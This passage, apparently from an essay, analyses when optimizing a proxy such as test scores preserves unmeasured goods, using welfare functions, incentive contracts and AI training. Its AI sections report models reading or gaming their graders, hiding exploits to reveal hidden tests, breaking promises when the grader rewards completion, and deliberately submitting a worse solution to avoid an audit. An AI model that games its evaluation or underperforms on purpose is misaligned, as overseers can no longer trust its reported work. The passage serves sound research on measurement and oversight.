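The three functions treat one unit of x as the natural match for one unit of y. This is a value judgment, and changing the units without adjusting the functions changes the judgment. Suppose the test awards two marks for each unit of basic skills, and someone enters the marks as x. At a θ of 0.5, the teacher's move from five to ten hours of drill then looks like this:

| Welfare function | x in the original units | x in marks |
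|---|---|---|
| (x + y)/2 | 6.25 → 7.5 (up 20%) | 8.75 → 12.5 (up 43%) |
| √(xy) | 6.12 → 7.07 (up 15%) | 8.66 → 10 (up 15%) |
| min(x, y) | 5 → 5 (no change) | 7.5 → 5 (down 33%) |

The lessons and the pupils are the same in both columns. Only the geometric mean gives the same percentage change in both, because doubling x multiplies that mean by √2 both before and after the reward. Expressing the original preferences in marks requires changing the average to (x/2 + y)/2 and the minimum to min(x/2, y).

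The test for whether y rises also depends on units. θ is measured in units of y per unit of x, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.25 when x is measured in marks. An hour of drill now yields two units of x, so y rises if θ is above 0.5 instead of 1.

Moving the zero of a scale can change the results even more. Suppose drill does nothing for thinking, and the examiner adds 5 to every thinking score, so that a pupil with no discussion scores 5 instead of 0. The teacher's move now changes the scores from (5, 10) to (10, 5). Under the geometric mean, welfare is 7.07 before and after, whereas on the old scale it fell from 5 to 0. One of the two scales misrepresents the pupils' loss, and we can't tell which from the formula.

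Designers of national indices face the same choices. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* describes how the UN changed the bounds used to scale life expectancy, education and income from 0 to 1. The UN also replaced the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean, so that the index would no longer treat the three as perfect substitutes. According to the article, the second change matters more for the trade-offs that the index implies.

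The switch to the geometric mean makes longer lives seem to add more in better-off countries. Suppose a country's score for life expectancy rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The arithmetic mean rises by 0.033 whatever the other two scores are. The geometric mean rises by about 0.046 if the other two scores are both 0.9, but by only about 0.022 if they are both 0.3. The increase is about twice as large in the better-off country, although it is about 6% of the index in both. Anyone who adds up welfare gains across countries has to decide whether to measure them by the difference or the percentage, and the ranking of outcomes within one country doesn't determine which is right.

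The weights can also change whether more drill raises or lowers welfare. If parents give thinking four times the weight of basic skills, w is 0.2. With σ at 1 and θ at 0.5, welfare then peaks at four hours of drill instead of ten. The teacher who starts at five hours is already past the peak, so moving to ten lowers welfare from 6.92 to 5.74, whereas the same move raised welfare under equal weights. As σ approaches zero, the peak moves to 6.67 hours whatever w is, and the choice of units alone determines which good counts as scarce.

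## Checking whether the production link survives stronger optimization

The joint condition requires a value for dy/dx, which usually comes from a period of weak optimization. A school that offers a small bonus for raising test scores may find that students' thinking improves along with the scores. If the school then makes the bonus ten times as large, or uses software to try thousands of lesson plans and keep whichever raises scores most, the old value of dy/dx may no longer hold.

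The net effect on y was θ − s, where θ is the by-product and s is the share of the extra effort taken from work on y. Stronger optimization can raise s by using up slack, and it can change θ by leading to another way of making x. It can also raise the recorded score without raising x.

### When slack runs out

Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week and spends three on drill and four on discussion, leaving three idle. An hour of drill yields one unit of basic skills (x) and half a unit of thinking (y), and an hour of discussion yields one unit of thinking. The pupils therefore have 3 units of x and 5.5 of y. A small bonus for test scores gets the teacher to fill the idle hours with drill, so x rises to 6 and y to 7. A bigger bonus can raise x further only if drill replaces discussion, and by the time the teacher drills for all ten hours, y has fallen to 5. The spillover rate from drill to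 thinking stayed at 0.5 throughout, but dy/dx went from +0.5 to −0.5 once the idle hours ran out. The school could not have predicted when this would happen from the test scores under the small bonus.

The online essay *Constructing Goodhart* uses the old story of a Soviet nail factory that planners judged by the number of nails it made, and that turned out huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The value of the nails depends on their number, size and strength. Extra machines affect only the number, so the number is a safe guide to buying machines. A smaller mould makes more nails, but each nail is smaller. That could improve both number and size if the factory had picked its mould at random and was making nails too big to be useful. But factories don't pick moulds at random. Everyone agrees to changes that improve one measure and harm none, so factories make those changes early and only trade-offs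 remain.

The essay therefore predicts that most real systems are already at the frontier. That seems too strong for organizations like the Indian schools, where many teachers had time to spare. The essay also goes too far in claiming that raising one measure from the frontier harms all the others, since the increase must harm at least one but not necessarily all. For example, a factory might make more nails by making them smaller but just as strong. As the essay points out, a factory with a culture of needless perfectionism can benefit from a push for quantity even when it is at the frontier.

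A comment thread under the essay gives a simpler case, in which welfare is x + y, the proxy is x, and x² + y² cannot exceed 2. Suppose x starts at 0.2 and y at 0.8. The optimizer can raise x to about 1.17 without reducing y, which increases welfare from 1 to 1.97, close to its maximum of 2. Beyond that point, raising x further reduces y, at first by about 1.5 units per unit of x and then by increasingly more. If the optimizer continues until x is as high as possible, y falls to zero and welfare falls to 1.41.

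### Another way to make x

A spillover rate depends on the method used to make x. Every cattle carcass yields a hide, but growing beef from cells in a tank yields none. If customers pay only for beef and tank-grown beef becomes slightly cheaper than ranched beef, the supply of hides collapses, even though beef production has reliably yielded hides for thousands of years.

The switch can lose a lot of y for a small gain in x. A teacher who drills for ten hours produces 10 units of basic skills (x) and, with a θ of 0.5, 5 units of thinking (y). If the school switches to software that teaches basic skills 20% faster but builds no thinking, it gets 12 units of x and none of y, so welfare falls from 7.5 to 6 under the average and from 7.07 to 0 under the geometric mean. A system that searches widely will probably find the software and make this mistake, whereas someone who only shifts hours between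 familiar lessons will not find it.

In AI, a proxy often gives the same score to very different behavior. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models raise their reward without doing what their designers intended, describes checkers that grade only final answers. A careful derivation and a guess with invented working then get the same mark. The answer may be correct in both cases, so x is real. But the guess lacks the sound reasoning that normally goes with a correct answer, and it may well take less work.

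*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a classifier that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of looking for signs of pneumonia. If one hospital has far more pneumonia patients than another, the hospital predicts pneumonia quite well on X-rays from those same hospitals. Accuracy on those X-rays therefore doesn't show that the classifier can recognize pneumonia in X-rays from elsewhere.

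### Changing the measurement

The teacher in Greenville who gave out test answers raised her pupils' scores without teaching them any geography. Wang and colleagues list digital equivalents, such as rewriting the tests, tampering with logs and exploiting a camera angle. In these cases, recorded x rises without a matching rise in real x, so the by-product of real x doesn't increase with the score. If cheating takes effort away from producing real x, both goods can fall while the score rises.

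Random measurement error is much less of a problem. *Constructing Goodhart* quotes the argument that if a proxy is the true goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, people should still push the proxy as high as they can, because the highest scores will tend to combine good luck with real quality. A careless but impartial examiner adds this kind of noise. Error becomes dangerous when the optimizer can influence it or learn enough about it to exploit it.

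Some AI systems try to find out how they are graded. Højmark and colleagues report that training versions of o3, an OpenAI model, searched for or opened the program grading them in up to a third of attempts at some tasks. In one case, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number. They also cite a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the model concealed exploits in its interim submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

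### The case for trusting the link

There is still a good argument that the link will often hold. Many things people value rise and fall together across the situations that are easy to reach. It may be hard to raise test scores a lot without raising literacy, and harder still to raise both without improving pupils' job prospects. The more goods a proxy includes, the harder it should be to raise the proxy without also raising the goods it leaves out.

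An optimizer also chooses actions rather than outcomes, and there are far fewer kinds of action than features of the world. Suppose a head teacher can change only the length of the school day, and each extra hour of lessons adds one unit of x and half a unit of y. The head then can't raise x without raising y. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model excludes such cases by letting the system vary every attribute freely within its budget, so we can't use it to learn how often real goods trade off.

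The reply is that greater capability separates the goods. Suppose the head gains a second option, software sessions that add one unit of x and a fifth of a unit of y per hour. Replacing two hours of lessons with four hours of software raises x by 2 and lowers y by 0.2. Each new technique gives an optimizer another way to mix the goods, and with enough techniques it can vary them almost as freely as in the model. Even then, it will set y at whatever level is convenient for raising x, which need not be the worst possible level.

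If this is right, a proxy can be somewhat wrong at each level of capability without doing much harm, but the tolerable error shrinks as capability grows. Safety then depends on whether proxies improve fast enough as optimizers get stronger. The outcome isn't obvious, because AI systems that are better at optimizing may also be better at learning what people want. Consumer markets offer a rough check at one level of capability. Firms pursue profit, ratings and good reviews, and the difference between what they sell and what buyers would really prefer gives some idea of how far some of the things people value are already being produced without the others.

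Goods can stop being produced together in many ways and stay linked in few, which is a fair reason to ask for evidence that the link holds. It isn't enough to require proof, because the number of ways the link could fail doesn't tell us how likely any of them is.

A theorem by Cross and colleagues bears on the margin of error. In their setup, researchers test an AI agent on states of the world sampled from a continuous, bounded space, and approve it if its values rarely differ from people's by more than a small tolerance. Cross and colleagues prove that however small the tolerance and however rare the disagreements, some agent passes the test and still drives human value to its minimum if its optimizing power grows without limit. The proof takes human values and adds a thin spike at the worst state, so that the agent ranks that state as the best. The spike can be so thin that the researchers'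 samples almost always miss it.

How long such a spike stays harmless depends on the optimizer. Cross and colleagues describe the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies the probability of each state by e^(k·g), where g is the value the agent gives the state and k is its optimizing power, and rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. Suppose one state in a million is worth 0 to people, but the agent values it at 1. Half of the remaining states are worth 0.5 to people and the other half 0.9, and the agent values them the same way. The agent starts with every state equally likely.

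| Optimizing power k | Average value by the agent's standard | Average value by people's standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 150 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

The proxy looks perfect up to an optimization power of 20, but nearly all the value disappears between 100 and 150. Both sides of the argument can cite this example, because there is a margin of error at low power but not at high power. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy in their proof is not natural, and they prove only that such proxies exist.

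### When the proxy leaves nothing out

One remedy is to reward every good that people value. Cross and colleagues call a proxy that does this a *tradeoff proxy*, since it may still weigh the goods differently than people do. Their theorem about bounded feasible sets showed that some tradeoff proxy still leads to a bad outcome exactly when the frontier contains one, regardless of the optimizer's method or starting point.

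For example, suppose the restaurant that trades meals against satisfaction produces x meals and y satisfaction, each on a scale from 0 to 10, with x² + y² at most 100, and people value x + y. The best point has about 7.07 of each, for a value of 14.1. Optimizing a proxy of 2x + y, which counts meals double, leads to 8.9 meals and 4.5 satisfaction, for a value of 13.4. Even optimizing 10x + y leaves a little satisfaction, for a value of about 10.9.

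The agent gives up all satisfaction only under a more unusual proxy, such as x + y²/40. This proxy rises whenever satisfaction rises, but the first small improvements add so little that the agent never gives up meals for them. It serves 10 units of meals with no satisfaction, and the value to people is 10. The theorem guarantees that some proxy of this kind exists for every point on the frontier. In this example, though, small errors in the weights do little harm.

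Including every good does provide some protection, because the agent always ends up at the frontier. The restaurant will not end up with zero meals and zero satisfaction, since any tradeoff proxy ranks some meals above none. A tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst feasible outcome only if no feasible change from that outcome improves some goods without harming others, and none harms some goods without improving others. Cross and colleagues give the example of a feasible set shaped like a tilted rhombus, but they consider such shapes unnatural.

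They also consider the opposite case unnatural. They call a feasible set "sturdy" if no tradeoff proxy can do even partial damage. The ranch is sturdy because its frontier is a single point. A set with two or more frontier points is sturdy only if people happen to value all of them equally.

None of this applies directly to a proxy that omits a good. Optimizing a tradeoff proxy for the ranch preserves the hides because they have some value under that proxy. A rancher who earns money only from beef has no reason to stop the hides from rotting, so a sturdy set doesn't guarantee the best outcome.

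An incomplete proxy can also do better than the theorem might suggest. Suppose a school's frontier runs from 10 units of basic skills and 8 of thinking to 4 of basic skills and 9 of thinking, and people value the sum. Some tradeoff proxy leads to the second point, worth 13. If the first point is the only way to reach 10 units of basic skills, a reward for basic skills alone leads there, and that point is worth 18. The theorem is about whether a bad proxy exists among all those that value everything. A reward for x alone is a single proxy, and its outcome depends on how much y there is where x is highest.

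### Code that passes tests

Real AI systems offer some evidence about whether unmeasured goods improve along with an optimized proxy. In 2023 Gao and colleagues found regular patterns in the losses from over-optimizing a proxy in GPT-3 language models. More recent work on software compares goods that people want in practice. Automated tests can check whether code works, and developers often use the results as a training reward. Software maintainers also want code that is readable, well documented and easy to change.

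METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a trial on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt each task without seeing the tests. The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions and judged none ready to use without changes.

| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
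|---|---|---|
| Main function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Agent wrote too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing was good evidence that the code did its main job, but it indicated little else. If quality were a by-product of working code, the last four rows should show a clear drop from left to right. But only four submissions passed, so each accounts for 25 percentage points, and a moderate link could easily go undetected. METR estimated that the passing submissions needed 26 more minutes of human work on average, compared with 42 minutes for all 15.

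A larger comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used actual maintainers. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software problems, and a "PR" is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already merged. They approved only 68% of these, so METR scaled the models' results to that baseline.

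After this adjustment, the rate at which maintainers would accept the models' code was 24.2 percentage points lower than the models' test score (standard error 2.7). The acceptance rate also improved more slowly than the test score across successive models, by 9.6 points a year, but the evidence for this is weaker (standard error 5.5). That yearly difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when counting only models that were the best available at release.

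These results fit a positive but incomplete link, in which better test scores bring some improvement in what maintainers want. But the link varied from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on more problems than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but most of the gain consisted of changes that maintainers would reject for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality.

Part of the link is also built into METR's method, which assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. METR checked 27 problems and found one where the tests had rejected a valid change. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes another problem where many valid solutions fail because the tests require a function with a particular name that a correct solution doesn't need.

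Neither comparison isolates the strength of optimization. The five models differ in how hard their developers trained them to pass tests, but also in size, data and many other ways. They also had only one attempt at each problem, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from 2025, so the gap may be quite different today.

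### Siding with the grader

Checkpoints, which are copies of a single model saved at different stages of its training, are a better test. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used four checkpoints of o3 from a reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. This run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

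While a grader rewards what the developers want, a model that serves the developers and a model that serves the grader behave the same way. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them further on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that required it to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, even though it needed that tool to finish the job.

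| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

We can read the grader's reward as the proxy and honesty as the unmeasured good. Promise-breaking fell from 24% to 9% in the third column, and an evaluator who looked only at that column might have concluded that training was making the model more honest. The second column shows how much of that honesty depended on the model's beliefs about the grader. A similar pattern appeared in a second task, where the model had an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator.

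Højmark and colleagues also measured the effect on harmless style choices, such as whether the model used single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the conflict was with the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the results changed comparatively little.

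The method seems to work reasonably well. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one each to please the grader, the user and the leadership, and the method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four evaluations. Højmark and colleagues also examined other explanations for the trend, including that later checkpoints absorb the documents better, and found none that adequately explained it. The results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, because the checkpoints had no safety training.

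Training a model to exploit its tests appears to strengthen the same tendency. Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to do this. On one question of coding style, changing the grader's supposed preference shifted the original model's behavior toward that preference by an average of 33 percentage points. It shifted the test-exploiting version's behavior by 86 points. For a similar pair based on another model, Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 2 and 15 points.

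Such training can also produce an unmeasured harm. Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which training on open reward hacking made models misbehave more in situations unlike those in the training. In the terms of the joint condition, raising the score this way increases a harm, z, that the grader doesn't measure. Changing the training instructions so that the rewarded behavior is closer to what they ask for can reduce the spread of misbehavior, though not always enough. Wang and colleagues' survey describes misconduct that extends to concealing intentions and can survive later safety training. Tests from an earlier stage would tend to miss this harm, because a model that hasn't yet learned to exploit its grader can't carry that habit into other situations.

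### Raising the pressure in steps

Since the link can change as optimization gets stronger, measuring it once is not enough. A school can raise a bonus a little at a time, and a developer can pause training at regular checkpoints. At each step, someone independent measures y and calculates how much it has changed per unit of x since the previous step. If this slope falls, the school or developer finds out why before continuing.

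The teacher with three idle hours shows why the comparison should be with the previous step. Here the school audits thinking each time drill has risen by an hour and a half:

| Basic skills (x) | Thinking (y) | Slope since the last audit | Slope since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.5 | | |
| 4.5 | 6.25 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 6 | 7 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 7.5 | 6.25 | −0.5 | +0.17 |
| 9 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

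At the fourth audit, y is still higher than when the program began, so the slope since the start is positive. But each additional hour of drill now reduces thinking, and the slope since the last audit is negative. A fall in the slope doesn't prove that the reward is doing harm, but it does mean the old value of dy/dx no longer applies and the school has to work out the joint condition again.

As in a randomized test, whoever earns the reward should not be able to prepare for the audit. Measuring x in a second way also helps, because tampering with the score then shows up as a disagreement between the two measures. For AI systems, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the o3 study, recommends auditing checkpoints during training instead of waiting until after release. Its results suggest auditing a model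 under more than one belief about what the grader rewards.

Smaller steps make the audit safer but harder to interpret. If each measurement of y in the table had an independent standard error of 0.25, the change between two successive slopes would have a standard error of about 0.41. A drop from +0.5 to −0.5 would be fairly clear, but a drop from +0.5 to +0.2 would be too small to distinguish from noise. Halving the steps doubles this error, so each audit would need four times as many pupils to be as precise.

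Even precise audits miss some failures. A new method of making x can appear suddenly, and in the Boltzmann example an audit at a power of 100 would have found only a slight loss just before a catastrophe. Harm can also arrive late, as it did with the payments to Britain's family doctors, and some harm may be irreversible by the time an audit detects it. An audit also covers only the goods and harms that someone thought to measure.

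An AI system may also recognize the audit. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt, some models treated the statement as a trap, and one reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. They also cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

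The last problem arises when developers use audit results to choose a model. If a developer discards every checkpoint that fails the audit and keeps adjusting the training until one passes, the audit becomes part of what the process optimizes, and passing it is weaker evidence about y. To learn whether y has held up, the developer needs another audit that wasn't used to choose the model.

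## Choosing how strongly and in what form to reward the measured good

An audit can show that a reward is too large, but someone still has to choose its initial size and decide whether to pay for x alone. Holmstrom and Milgrom derived a formula for the best size when an employer can measure only one of two tasks, and described a case in which it is zero.

### The best size of a bonus

A teacher chooses how much effort to put into basic skills, t₁, and into thinking, t₂. The school gains a benefit B(t₁, t₂), and C(t₁, t₂) measures the teacher's time and trouble. Test scores equal t₁ plus random noise with variance σ₁² (unrelated to σ, the elasticity of substitution). The school pays a fixed salary plus a bonus of α₁ per point.

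The teacher's risk aversion is r, so a noisy bonus costs her the equivalent of ½rα₁²σ₁². Because the salary only divides the gains between her and the school, the best bonus maximizes their total gain, B − C − ½rα₁²σ₁².

Subscripts on B and C stand for derivatives. B₁ is the extra benefit from a little more t₁, and C₁₂ is the amount by which more work on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. It is positive if the tasks compete for the teacher's energy and negative if doing one makes the other easier.

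The teacher works on basic skills until the marginal cost equals the bonus, so C₁ = α₁. Thinking earns no bonus, so she works on it until C₂ = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that this point comes at a positive amount of work, because teachers teach some thinking without being paid extra for it. If t₁ rises, t₂ has to adjust to keep C₂ at zero. This requires C₁₂·dt₁ + C₂₂·dt₂ = 0, so:

dt₂/dt₁ = −C₁₂/C₂₂

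One more unit of t₁ therefore adds B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ to the school's benefit. It adds α₁ to the teacher's cost, since C₁ = α₁ and small changes in t₂ cost her nothing. To get that unit, the school has to raise the bonus by C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂, and each unit of bonus adds rα₁σ₁² to the cost of risk. Setting the gain equal to the two costs gives the best bonus:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

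The numerator is the left side of the joint condition, written in efforts instead of goods. C₁₂/C₂₂ is the share of extra effort on x that is taken from work on y, called s in earlier sections. A by-product raises B₁, because drill that also builds thinking is worth more to the school. If each unit of effort makes one unit of its own good, the numerator is W_x + W_y(θ − s).

The table sets B₁, B₂, C₁₁, C₂₂ and rσ₁² to 1.

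| C₁₂ | Change in t₂ per unit of t₁ | Best bonus, α₁ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 1.5/1.75, or about 0.86 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2, or 0.50 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5/1.75, or about 0.29 |

A perfectly accurate test would raise the three bonuses to 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so better measurement of x doesn't remove the reason to pay less when the tasks compete. If B₂ were 3 in the last row, the numerator would be −0.5 and the formula would give a negative bonus, which would pay teachers for lower scores. Because teachers can lower scores without any effort, the school should instead offer no bonus, however accurate the test.

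### How preferences enter the formula

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the formula includes the cross-partials of C but not those of B, because the teacher decides how to divide the work and responds to her own costs and pay, whatever the school values. Preference complementarity still affects the size of the bonus, because B₁ and B₂ depend on how much of each good there is, and the scarcer good is worth more when the two are valued jointly.

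Suppose the tasks compete as in the last row above, and B is twice the constant-elasticity welfare function with equal weights. The next table gives the best bonus for each of three teachers who differ in what they do without a bonus.

| Effort on basic skills and thinking without a bonus | σ infinite | σ = 1 | σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
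| 6 and 2 | 0.29 | −0.13 | −0.38 |

If the skills are perfect substitutes, the right bonus doesn't depend on how the teacher initially divides her effort. If parents value the skills jointly, the bonus should be somewhat smaller when her efforts are already balanced and much larger when she neglects basic skills. When she neglects thinking, as in the last row, the school should not pay for scores at all. So even if a survey shows that parents value the skills jointly, the school can't set the size of the bonus, or decide whether to offer one, until it knows which skill is lacking.

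### When the best bonus is zero

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1, the best bonus is zero for any starting point. The proposition formalizes their example of the homeowner and the contractor, but the task numbers are reversed from the formula, so t₁ is now the unmeasured task (care and courtesy) and t₂ the measured one (punctuality). They keep the example's two assumptions. The job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, so B(0, t₂) = 0, and attention moves freely between the tasks, so the contractor's cost depends only on total effort. They also assume that he is willing to do some work for a fixed fee and will divide it as the homeowner asks.

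With a fixed fee, the contractor has no reason to favor either task, so the homeowner gets a sensible mixture. Even a tiny bonus for punctuality shifts all of his attention from care to punctuality. A penalty for punctuality fails too, because the contractor then ignores punctuality and works less. These results hold even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

To see how much the first assumption matters, suppose the contractor's cost is ½(T − 10)², where T is total hours. He then works ten hours for a fixed fee. With a bonus of 1 per hour of punctuality, he works eleven hours, all on punctuality, and bears a cost of 0.5. If the homeowner's benefit is twice the geometric mean of the hours spent on the two tasks, the bonus reduces the total gain from 10 to −0.5. If the benefit is the sum of the hours, the bonus raises the total gain from 10 to 10.5. The contractor behaves identically in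 both cases, so whether the bonus is worth offering here depends only on the homeowner's preferences.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use the proposition to explain why contracts for home remodeling rarely reward finishing on time, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. Commercial construction is more standardized, so buyers can specify and check its quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom make a similar point about factories that pay by the piece, which often monitor quality carefully.

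### Paying for both goods together

When people value two goods jointly but the goods compete in production, an employer who can observe y at least some of the time has better options. One is to pay for the combination, as in MacDonald and Marx's scheme, which gives large rewards only for success in several activities. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2009), in *Gaming and Strategic Ambiguity in Incentive Provision*, explain that each task in that model either succeeds or fails, so a contract needs at most four levels of pay. The more the employer values the tasks jointly, the more of the reward should go to a double success.

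Suppose a teacher divides one unit of effort between drill and discussion. Her chance of success at each equals the effort she puts into it, and the two outcomes are independent. She enjoys drill more than discussion, by an amount worth €10 per unit of effort. If the school pays €50 for each success, her expected bonus is €50 however she divides her effort, so she only drills. If it pays €200 for a double success and nothing otherwise, an even split earns her €50 on average and specializing earns her nothing, so she puts 52.5% of her effort into drill. The school's expected cost is about the same under both schemes, but under the second she treats the two tasks as complements.

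This works only if the school can observe success at both tasks. If it never observes thinking, the only bonus it can pay is for scores. A rough indicator of thinking may help, but it then becomes part of the proxy, and the problem returns for any part of thinking it misses.

The other option is to keep the agent unsure how the employer will weight the tasks. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, mention American law schools, which knew the formula behind a magazine's rankings. Some cut full-time enrollment to raise median admission scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. A school that didn't know the weights would have had a reason to do fairly well on everything.

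In their model, one of two tasks is easier for the agent, and only the agent knows which. If pay rises linearly with performance and the weights are known, no set of contracts can get both types of agent to work on both tasks. Ederer and colleagues instead toss a coin to decide which task will earn more. A risk-averse agent then puts some effort into both, because working on only one would earn little if the other were chosen.

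The 2009 draft solves the simplest version, in which only the task chosen by the toss earns anything. Suppose the harder task costs 25% more per unit of effort, and the chosen task pays 2.25 per unit. Certain pay of 1.125 per unit for both tasks would get 1.125 units of the easier task and none of the harder one. The coin toss gives the following results:

| Agent's risk aversion, r | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
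|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Below about 0.1 | All of it | None |

The agent balances effort across the tasks because the agent dislikes risk, and the employer has to compensate the agent for bearing that risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract is better if the agent is not risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, if the employer already knows which task the agent prefers, or if the employer places too little value on having both tasks done together.

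Both performances must be verifiable in the model, but in the simplest version the employer needs to measure only the task that the toss selects, which could save a lot of money if y is expensive to measure. In another version, from the 2009 draft, the employer sees both results and bases pay on whichever requires the smaller payment, which gives the agent a further reason to balance them. Neither version works if y is never observable, because the agent knows that the employer can't pay for it.

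### Constraining the agent

An employer who can't observe y may still be able to protect the work that produces it. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that making competing activities less attractive, or banning them, can substitute for paying for a task. Many offices ban personal phone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit such as 2% of working hours. In their model, when performance is hard to measure, the best bonus is small and the best restrictions are tighter. They offer this as an explanation for the rigid rules of bureaucracies.

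A school could similarly reserve four of a teacher's ten hours for discussion and pay a bonus for scores. If drill builds no thinking and σ is 1, welfare falls from 5 to about 4.9 when she moves from five hours of each to six of drill and four of discussion. Without the rule, welfare would fall to zero. The school has to check only the timetable, but a teacher could still spend the four hours discussing exam technique.

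Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend separating tasks where possible. One teacher could teach basic skills and receive a bonus, while another led discussions on a fixed salary. The first teacher would then have no discussions to neglect. Separating tasks is harder with contractors, because the person who has to finish a kitchen on time also has to do the work carefully.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter constraint, which holds every omitted attribute at its starting level. In their Proposition 2, the proxy equals true utility with the omitted attributes fixed at those levels, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility as long as the system keeps them there.

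In the content-recommendation example, suppose the system starts with 3 points of each attribute and a utility of 12. Holding diversity and well-being at 3 lets revenue and engagement rise to about 6.4 each, so utility reaches 18.8, compared with 14.1 without the constraint. But if diversity and well-being start at 7 and the other two at 1, diversity and well-being use 98 of the 100 units of budget, so the system can't improve anything and utility stays at 16, although 20 is possible.

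Changing the proxy repeatedly, as in Proposition 5, avoids getting stuck. At each step, people choose the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity (utility gained per unit of resources), let the system trade one for the other, and hold the rest fixed. From the second starting point, trading diversity for revenue until each is 5 raises utility to 18. Doing the same with well-being and engagement raises it to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best state if utility is concave, the cost function is convex, and their compactness condition holds.

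Neth objects that the process requires people to measure things they couldn't measure in the first place. They must be able to track every attribute, because any of them may enter the proxy at some step. They must also know each attribute's sensitivity, which depends on true utility, and verify that the remaining attributes stay constant. Someone who could do all that would hardly need a proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves say that it is difficult to make a system avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

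The objection is strong against the general remedy but weaker against partial versions, such as reserved hours, that protect known inputs to a known good. Neth also suggests a less demanding alternative of optimizing the best available proxy, stopping when things get worse and looking for a better proxy. This resembles the stepwise audit but requires people to know only whether welfare is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to tell when effects arrive late or have several causes.

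Holding y exactly constant would also be a mistake when making x produces y. A rancher who had to keep the number of hides constant could not raise more cattle without destroying some hides. Setting a minimum level for y avoids this problem.

### From paid workers to trained AI systems

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI. An AI system divides a fixed budget of resources, such as computation, among several dimensions of quality, and its developers evaluate only some of them. The system partly pursues a good evaluation, with weight λ, and partly pursues what the developers want. Wang and Huang prove that whenever λ is above zero, the system puts too little into the unevaluated dimensions, provided that an additional unit of resources always helps most in the dimension that has the least.

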